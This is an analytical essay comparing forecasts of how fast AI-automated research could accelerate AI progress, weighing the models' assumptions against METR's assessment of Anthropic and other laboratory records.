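Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Because half of recent progress came from growing compute, three years of overall progress corresponds to six years of software progress at the recent rate.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how the first two inputs interact. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so six years of software progress is 24 doublings. With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 11 days. This simplified version assumes that λ is 0.6, labour has half the weight in research, and the limits of software are too far away to matter.

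| Initial speed-up | r | Time for three years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.2 | 7 weeks |
| 8 | 1.2 | 6 months |
| 8 | 1 | 9 months |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2 years |
| 8 | 0.6 | 5.6 years |

Halving the initial speed-up doubles the time, but halving r from 1.2 to 0.6 makes it 11 times as long, because each doubling then takes 15% longer than the one before. Even with an r of 0.6, the company would make more than a year and a half of AI progress in its first twelve months. The initial speed-up matters more for forecasting that first year, while r and the limits matter more for forecasting how far progress goes.

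The initial speed-up is based largely on surveys. Five researchers from leading AI companies gave answers equivalent to a tenfold speed-up of software progress when asked for the total. Their estimates of the separate gains, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, multiplied to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, lower than either figure.

They estimate about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*. Much of the difference comes from r, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 4. They assume that research grows by only 0.6 of a doubling between the median and the superhuman researcher, while the value of the AI's work grows about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. They argue that measuring how little compute new algorithms need to match old models misses the value of abilities that old algorithms could never reach with any amount of compute. Their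 example is the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and never match the best chess programs. That is a good reason to expect efficiency data to understate r, but it doesn't show that r is 4. That figure depends on the fivefold gain, which comes from the survey of eight friends discussed earlier.

### A model with growing compute

Lifland said on AXRP in August 2026 that the human-only years were the weakest part of the *AI 2027* method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. The AI Futures Project dropped them from its December 2025 model, which has three stages and allows compute to grow throughout. In the first stage, AI takes over coding, and the model extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this requires. In the second, AI research taste rises to the level of the best human researcher. In the third,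 AI does all the research and improves until it nears the limits of intelligence.

The feedback in the last stage depends on two quantities. One is how much a tenfold gain in software efficiency improves research taste, and with it the value of each experiment. The other is how much the company's accumulated research has to grow to produce the next tenfold gain. If taste becomes five times as good and research has to grow only threefold, progress accelerates. If the numbers are reversed, progress slows unless more compute or better coding makes up the difference. The ratio of the two quantities' logarithms plays the same role as r.

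Better coding alone can't drive this stage. Lifland recalled on AXRP that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold in the model.

With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. The new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old forecast's median, which was about a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence.

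Most of the slowdown comes from a new estimate of how quickly research taste improves. In the old model, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Taste alone produces feedback that strong in only 17% of the new simulations.

The start of takeoff also moved later. With every input at its median, the old model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one puts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller effect from AI help before the milestone, and about one year each to updated inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute. In January 2026 the team corrected its comparison of the two models, which made takeoff in the new model slightly slower still.

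Part of the change corrected a mistake in the old model, which assumed that if AI doubled researchers' productivity, software would improve twice as fast for as long as that help lasted. But as Lifland explained on AXRP, later improvements are harder to find, so the same help produces less progress. The takeoff forecast avoided this mistake because its estimates of how many years humans alone would need already allow for discoveries getting harder. The multiplier compares AI-assisted and unassisted research at the same stage.

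### One example under nine sets of assumptions

None of these models makes it easy to see how much of the answer comes from λ and how much from the limit on experiments. To illustrate both, suppose one laboratory's chips run 1,000 AI workers for each human employee. Each AI worker is as able as a person and 30 times as fast, but the laboratory's experiment compute stays the same.

Its research labour is 30,000 times the human level with no parallel penalty. With λ at 0.5, it is about 950 times the human level if the penalty doesn't apply to speed and 170 times if it does. Putting the labour figure into the constant-elasticity formula, with equal weights for labour and compute, gives the immediate speed-up of research.

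| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 173 | 18 | 2 |
| 950 | 31 | 10 | 2 |
| 170 | 13 | 7 | 2 |

The treatment of experiments matters most. In the middle row, it changes the speed-up from 31 to 2. It also determines whether the other assumptions matter. The three ways of counting labour give results that differ 13-fold at ρ = 0, about 2.5-fold at −0.2, and hardly at all at −1.

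The number of copies affects the speed-up less than one might expect. If each worker needs 100 times as much compute, the laboratory can run only 10 times its human staff. With λ at 0.5 and full weight for speed, the speed-up then drops from 31 to about 10 at ρ = 0, and from 10 to 6 at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = −0.2, changing labour's weight from 0.5 to 0.4 has nearly the same effect.

If the speed-up stayed constant, the 19 years of human-only work in *AI 2027* would take 40 days at a factor of 173, almost two years at 10, and nine and a half years at 2. Forecasters who agree about the chips, the number of copies and their speed can therefore still disagree about whether the step takes weeks or most of a decade.

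The table also helps to check whether a forecast's assumptions are consistent. At ρ = −0.2 with equal weights and fixed compute, no amount of labour can speed up research more than 32-fold, so under those values more labour alone can't produce the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland exceed this limit by assuming that better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, which works like extra compute in the formula. The high multipliers therefore depend mainly on how far taste can improve beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess at least 1,000-fold, without any direct measurement.

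### Criticism of the method

The most detailed criticism is of the model that predicts when the superhuman coder will arrive, which is where the takeoff forecast begins. titotal (2025), a computational physicist, examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and found little evidence for some of its most important choices.

One version of the model assumed that METR's time horizon would double in 4.5 months and that each later doubling would take 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029. As titotal points out, this date would be the same even if the horizon started at a nanosecond. The original model also treated the 10% as exactly known, although it was one of the inputs that most affected the result.

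titotal grants that such a curve could still be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but wants evidence that it suits this case. *AI 2027* offered several arguments for it, including that companies now release models sooner after training them. According to titotal, a shrinking delay would make recent progress look faster than it really was, so the argument points the other way. Lifland agreed to remove it, and an updated version of the model allowed for uncertainty about the 10%.

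These faults weaken the forecast's dates more than its estimate of how long takeoff will last. The takeoff calculation assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so a later arrival would delay the whole sequence without necessarily making it longer.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but argues that in several places it requires too close a match with past data. A forecaster who expects a trend to change can't prove it from the trend so far. But if past data can't determine the shape of the curve, the forecaster should run the model with several shapes and report how far the forecast date moves.

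Lunt goes further in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and objects to the whole procedure, using the takeoff forecast as the example. The forecasters split the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher into four cases, with probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%, and guess how long each would take. Lunt suspects that the probabilities are fairly close to 25% because the forecasters had little reason to prefer any of the four. The later steps have the same weakness, since the forecasters don't explain why the second step should take humans 19 years and not one month or 1,000 years. Averaging many such guesses doesn't help much if they are all wrong in the same direction, and the statistics make the result look better founded than it is.

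The point about shared errors is strong. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that they each chose some of the inputs and didn't have time to estimate them all independently. The simulation can't correct a bias they share, however many times it runs. Lunt's conclusion that the analysis adds nothing to intuition is less convincing. The 19-year figure has a derivation, and a reader who doubts the 5 years behind it can put in 10 and see the result. Lunt's own forecast, that language models will level off, also rests on intuition, as Lunt admits.

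Kokotajlo and Lifland conceded much of the criticism in a disclaimer added in December 2025, eight months after publication. They wrote that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain. They consider such judgment necessary because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. On AXRP, Lifland called this an unavoidable problem for now and hoped for a trend that people with different intuitions could agree to extrapolate. He thought METR's time horizon came closest, but its set of tasks is basically saturated.

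The AI Futures Project defends formal models as a way to make its reasoning open to inspection. An outsider found the flaw in the curve by reading the published code, which supports this. But the team also reports that improvements to its model changed its forecasts more than new evidence about AI did. If fixing a model can move its median date by several years, its published intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they cover doubts about the model's inputs but not its structure. Kokotajlo trusts the new model less for takeoff speeds than for the date when takeoff begins.

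### A checklist for reading a forecast

1. Check the units. A multiplier of 250 in *AI 2027* compares progress with what humans alone would achieve at that stage, when discoveries are harder, as Second Thoughts notes about the later figure of 2,500. It doesn't mean 250 times today's pace. A year of "AI progress" may or may not include the contribution of new chips. Headline dates also come in three kinds, which AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* separates: the median of many simulations, the result with every input at its median, and the forecaster's own view after adjustments.

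2. Look for double counting. A number of human equivalents already includes speed, so the forecast shouldn't multiply by speed again. Separate gains can overlap too, which may be why the five researchers' separate estimates multiplied to nearly three times their overall answer.

3. Ask which inputs move together. In the AI Futures Model, 17% of all simulations have feedback from taste as strong as in *AI 2027*, but among those in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027 the share is 35%. A reader who combines an early date from one forecast with a takeoff speed from another loses this connection. The connection is itself an assumption, and Kokotajlo isn't sure it is right. He suggests that a later takeoff might be faster because more chips would have piled up by then.

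4. Find out what happens to compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland and Davidson and Houlden hold it fixed, which makes their takeoffs slower than they would be if chip supplies kept growing. A forecast that lets compute grow may predict a fast takeoff even where software feedback alone would die out.

5. Read the definition of the starting point. The superhuman coder and the AI with which Davidson and Houlden begin both have 30-fold speed and numbers built in, while the automated coder in the later model needs neither. A forecast that starts from the weaker milestone has more ground to cover, so its takeoff can look slower even if it expects superintelligence on the same date.

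## Comparing the assumptions with laboratory records

Takeoff forecasts usually describe a company where AI does all the research, often on a fixed stock of chips. No such company exists yet. Anthropic and OpenAI still rely on human researchers and keep adding chips, so their records can test only parts of the forecasts' calculations. The best-documented part is how research labour translates into faster progress, because Anthropic let outsiders examine its data on labour and progress.

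### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on headcount, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

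METR mainly measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR concludes overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

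METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but considers this share very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. New training methods, for example, can speed up progress without research help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and traced the acceleration to reasoning models.

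The figure of 1.9 also depends on how the analyst calculates it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. The first would affect the result directly. If Anthropic's earlier rate of progress was a quarter higher than the index shows, the same recent rate would be an acceleration of only 1.5.

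Much of the evidence for a lasting change in the rate of progress comes from three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the unreleased models.

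METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Even if METR is right, its finding is little evidence about a takeoff on fixed chips, since Anthropic's compute is still growing. The increase in labour has also been too small to reveal a distant ceiling on research speed. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, tripling labour speeds up research 1.7-fold at ρ = 0 and 1.5-fold at ρ = −1. METR's data are too rough to distinguish these results, although ρ = 0 implies no ceiling and ρ = −1 implies a maximum speedup of 2-fold.

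Outsiders can't check the analysis of bottlenecks because Anthropic removed it from the public version. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. To estimate λ, σ and r, a forecaster would need data on headcount, compute and algorithmic efficiency. METR has now seen these data for one company, but says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the dispute.

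### From productivity to pace

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than the benchmarks show. In interviews and informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

If both figures were sound, the exponent for converting labour to pace would be about 0.26, because 12 to the power 0.26 is 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested an exponent of about 0.55. At that value, a twelvefold gain should have made progress 3.9 times as fast.

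However, the two figures cover different periods. The twelvefold gain applies to the best model in October, while the 1.9 is an average over a year in which staff mostly used weaker models. In March 2026 the median self-reported gain was fourfold, and using that instead of twelvefold would give an exponent of 0.46.

Growing training compute also raises benchmark scores, which further complicates the conversion. Suppose compute growth produced half of Anthropic's earlier progress and has kept contributing at the same rate. Software progress must then have become 2.8 times as fast for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast.

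| Productivity gain of staff | Exponent if total progress is the measure (1.9) | Exponent if software progress is the measure (2.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

Crediting AI with only 80% of the acceleration lowers the exponents again. In the first column, 0.46 becomes 0.34 and 0.26 becomes 0.19.

The choice of self-report matters even more when estimating how far experiment compute limits progress. With equal weights, unchanged experiment compute and total progress as the measure, a fourfold gain in labour fits a ρ of about −0.2, which implies a ceiling of 32 times the original rate of progress. A twelvefold gain fits a ρ of about −0.94 and a ceiling of about 2 times, so extra labour could speed up Anthropic's progress only slightly more. The two polls were taken seven months apart at the same company, but they would support opposite sides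 of the argument about compute.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

METR calls the polls very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of METR's reasons: staff put little effort into their answers, and an improvement in one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

A true twelvefold gain would also be hard to achieve, because an employee would have to do in five minutes what used to take an hour. If meetings, decisions and waiting used to take 10% of the time and AI doesn't shorten them, the gain can't exceed tenfold, even if everything else becomes instant. People who answer a quick poll probably think of the tasks they hand to AI and forget the rest of their work.

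Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the earlier fourfold claim would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, without burning out. The writer would radically shorten his forecast timelines if he believed this.

Surveys elsewhere have produced smaller numbers. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR thinks may be because they remembered how badly people had judged such gains before.

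The best-known example is METR's own trial, which used data from February to June 2025. METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers worked about 20% more slowly with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of that time are long out of date, so the slowdown is not evidence about Anthropic today. The developers' error is still relevant because they misjudged even the direction of the effect on work they knew well.

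METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the benefit.

Records of what people did with AI have a different bias, because they cover only the tasks for which people chose to use it. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures are closer to an upper limit, since someone could make a 13-fold saving on those tasks and still gain much less over a whole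 working week.

### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates the productivity gain without relying on people's own assessments of their productivity. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day (that is, added it to the company's shared programs) in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

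Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and AI lets them produce 8 times as much code but helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Kwa shows that this result hardly depends on how easily extra code can replace other work, such as thinking and talking to colleagues, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly.

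| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will spend less time coding. They can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to produce the extra code. The two effects almost cancel when code output rises by a factor of about e² (7.4), which is why Kwa called his note *Because 8 ≈ e²*.

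Kwa finds the first row implausible because researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time on coding, so he puts the elasticity at 0.5 or higher. This estimate is evidence against the idea that the human parts of research rigidly limit the rest, because in that case code output could only have doubled. It isn't evidence about σ, which concerns experiment compute.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. In the 2025 trial, ten developers with comparable tasks wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy, the increase after adjusting for wordiness is about 4.4-fold. With that adjustment, the total gain is 1.8 to 2.1 in a version of the model where AI helps less with important code. AI also encourages people to write programs they would otherwise not have written, and some may write more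 code simply because it has become fun.

Kwa's central estimate is a 2.5-fold productivity gain from coding agents alone, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, Kwa's simplest figure, a 2.83-fold gain, would make the company's overall progress 1.77 times as fast. METR's figure for overall progress four months later, 1.9 times as fast, would correspond to a 3.2-fold productivity gain. The code record therefore fits the benchmark record far better than the twelvefold self-report does, but the fit depends on an exponent that nobody has measured.

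### Why Anthropic's earlier statements sounded lower

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview that the acceleration of its research was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. In its August risk report, it wrote that research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's November figure was 1.9.

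Part of the increase comes from newer data. METR says its estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it added models that Anthropic hadn't released. The definitions also differ, since the April statement covers only acceleration caused by AI, while the 1.9 includes every cause. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI would have been 1.18 times as fast as before, and AI raised that to 1.9, a factor of 1.6. METR's central figures are therefore consistent with Anthropic's denial that AI had doubled the pace of progress.

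Anthropic was also less certain in private than in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version of the August report was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

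The difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The measurements are too uncertain to distinguish a true value of 1.9 from one of 2.1.

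Kwa adds that this kind of threshold ignores growth in compute. If Anthropic's compute grew eightfold in two years while AI made its researchers 3.5 times as productive, research would go 5.1 times as fast, with AI contributing a factor of 2.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

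### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads, with people still supervising. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This is the most direct record of progress towards full automation, but Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, and models may not rate this accurately.

Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work wouldn't directly show how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking any staff time and gave no help with the rest, staff could do only 1.35 times as much. METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. So most of the current gain probably comes from the 74% of work that people still lead.

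thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Two data points can support very different dates. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% about a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. Either curve could also flatten if the remaining work is harder to automate, and the last few per cent could have the largest effect on speed.

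In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its post *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A company can honestly count such tasks as successes, but someone forecasting fully automated research can't, because no people would be available to intervene.

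In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tests the forecasts against OpenAI's internal data. In that data, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict. Naam finds that the work in Google's data is also messier, and the tasks shorter, than the benchmarks suggest. He mostly leaves out Anthropic because it hasn't released equally detailed figures.

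This is better evidence about everyday research than a benchmark score. But as models improve, people give them harder and vaguer tasks, so the success rate for tasks of a given length can stay flat even though the models are getting better. Naam's comparison also covers only a few months.

### Tasks without a clear test of success

The AECI consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so METR limits its conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified work. METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tests public models on longer and more open-ended tasks.

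Some AI abilities continue to improve exponentially on checkable tasks, but results are much weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its staff's job, and the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

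The evaluation task is a fairly direct test of research taste, the ability that drives the later stages of *AI 2027* and of the AI Futures Project's newer model. The result suggests that models' research taste is well behind their coding ability. However, METR's staff may have preferred ideas like their own, and the test covers only one laboratory's opinion of one kind of design. It also covers only public models, whereas Anthropic's recent acceleration is clearest in unreleased ones.

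Together, the update and the Anthropic assessment show that progress on well-specified tasks has doubled despite AI's weak judgement. People at Anthropic still supply the judgement, so the doubling doesn't measure how fast research would go without them. McCandlish takes METR's report to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Discoveries outside the laboratories

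If AI adds a lot of useful research labour, public discoveries should also become more frequent. METR (2026) looked for such a change in several fields, using January 2026 as a possible turning point. The discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply by August. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, although their importance is hard to measure. Optimisations, such as faster versions of known algorithms, showed no dramatic change.

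The last result is the most relevant to takeoff forecasts, because the feedback loop depends on better algorithms. Ease of testing can't explain the difference between the fields, since a faster algorithm is about as easy to test as a security flaw. Researchers may have already found more of the easy improvements in algorithms, which would mean a lower r. But AI companies have good reasons to keep better algorithms secret, and METR counted only public discoveries. The note therefore can't rule out a large acceleration inside the laboratories.

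### Is *AI 2027* ahead or behind?

thezvi and Naam grade the scenario in opposite ways. thezvi says that METR's finding puts the acceleration of AI research several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, while Naam finds AI far behind it on real tasks. They are grading different predictions. A company can speed up its research with an AI that needs frequent help, as long as enough people are there to give it.

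Other forecasters expected a smaller speed-up. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR thought diminishing returns and the need for more compute would make a large speed-up difficult. Its finding favours those who gave extra labour more weight, unless the acceleration turns out to be closer to the low end of METR's range.

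The finding can't be compared directly with the takeoff forecast, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier measures only AI's effect on algorithmic progress. To convert the finding, suppose again that growing compute supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and still supplies the same amount. If AI caused 80% of the extra progress, it made algorithmic progress about 2.1 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast gives a superhuman coder a multiplier of 5 and assumes that this coder arrives in March 2027. To match the forecast on that date, AI's multiplier at Anthropic would have to more than double in about five months.
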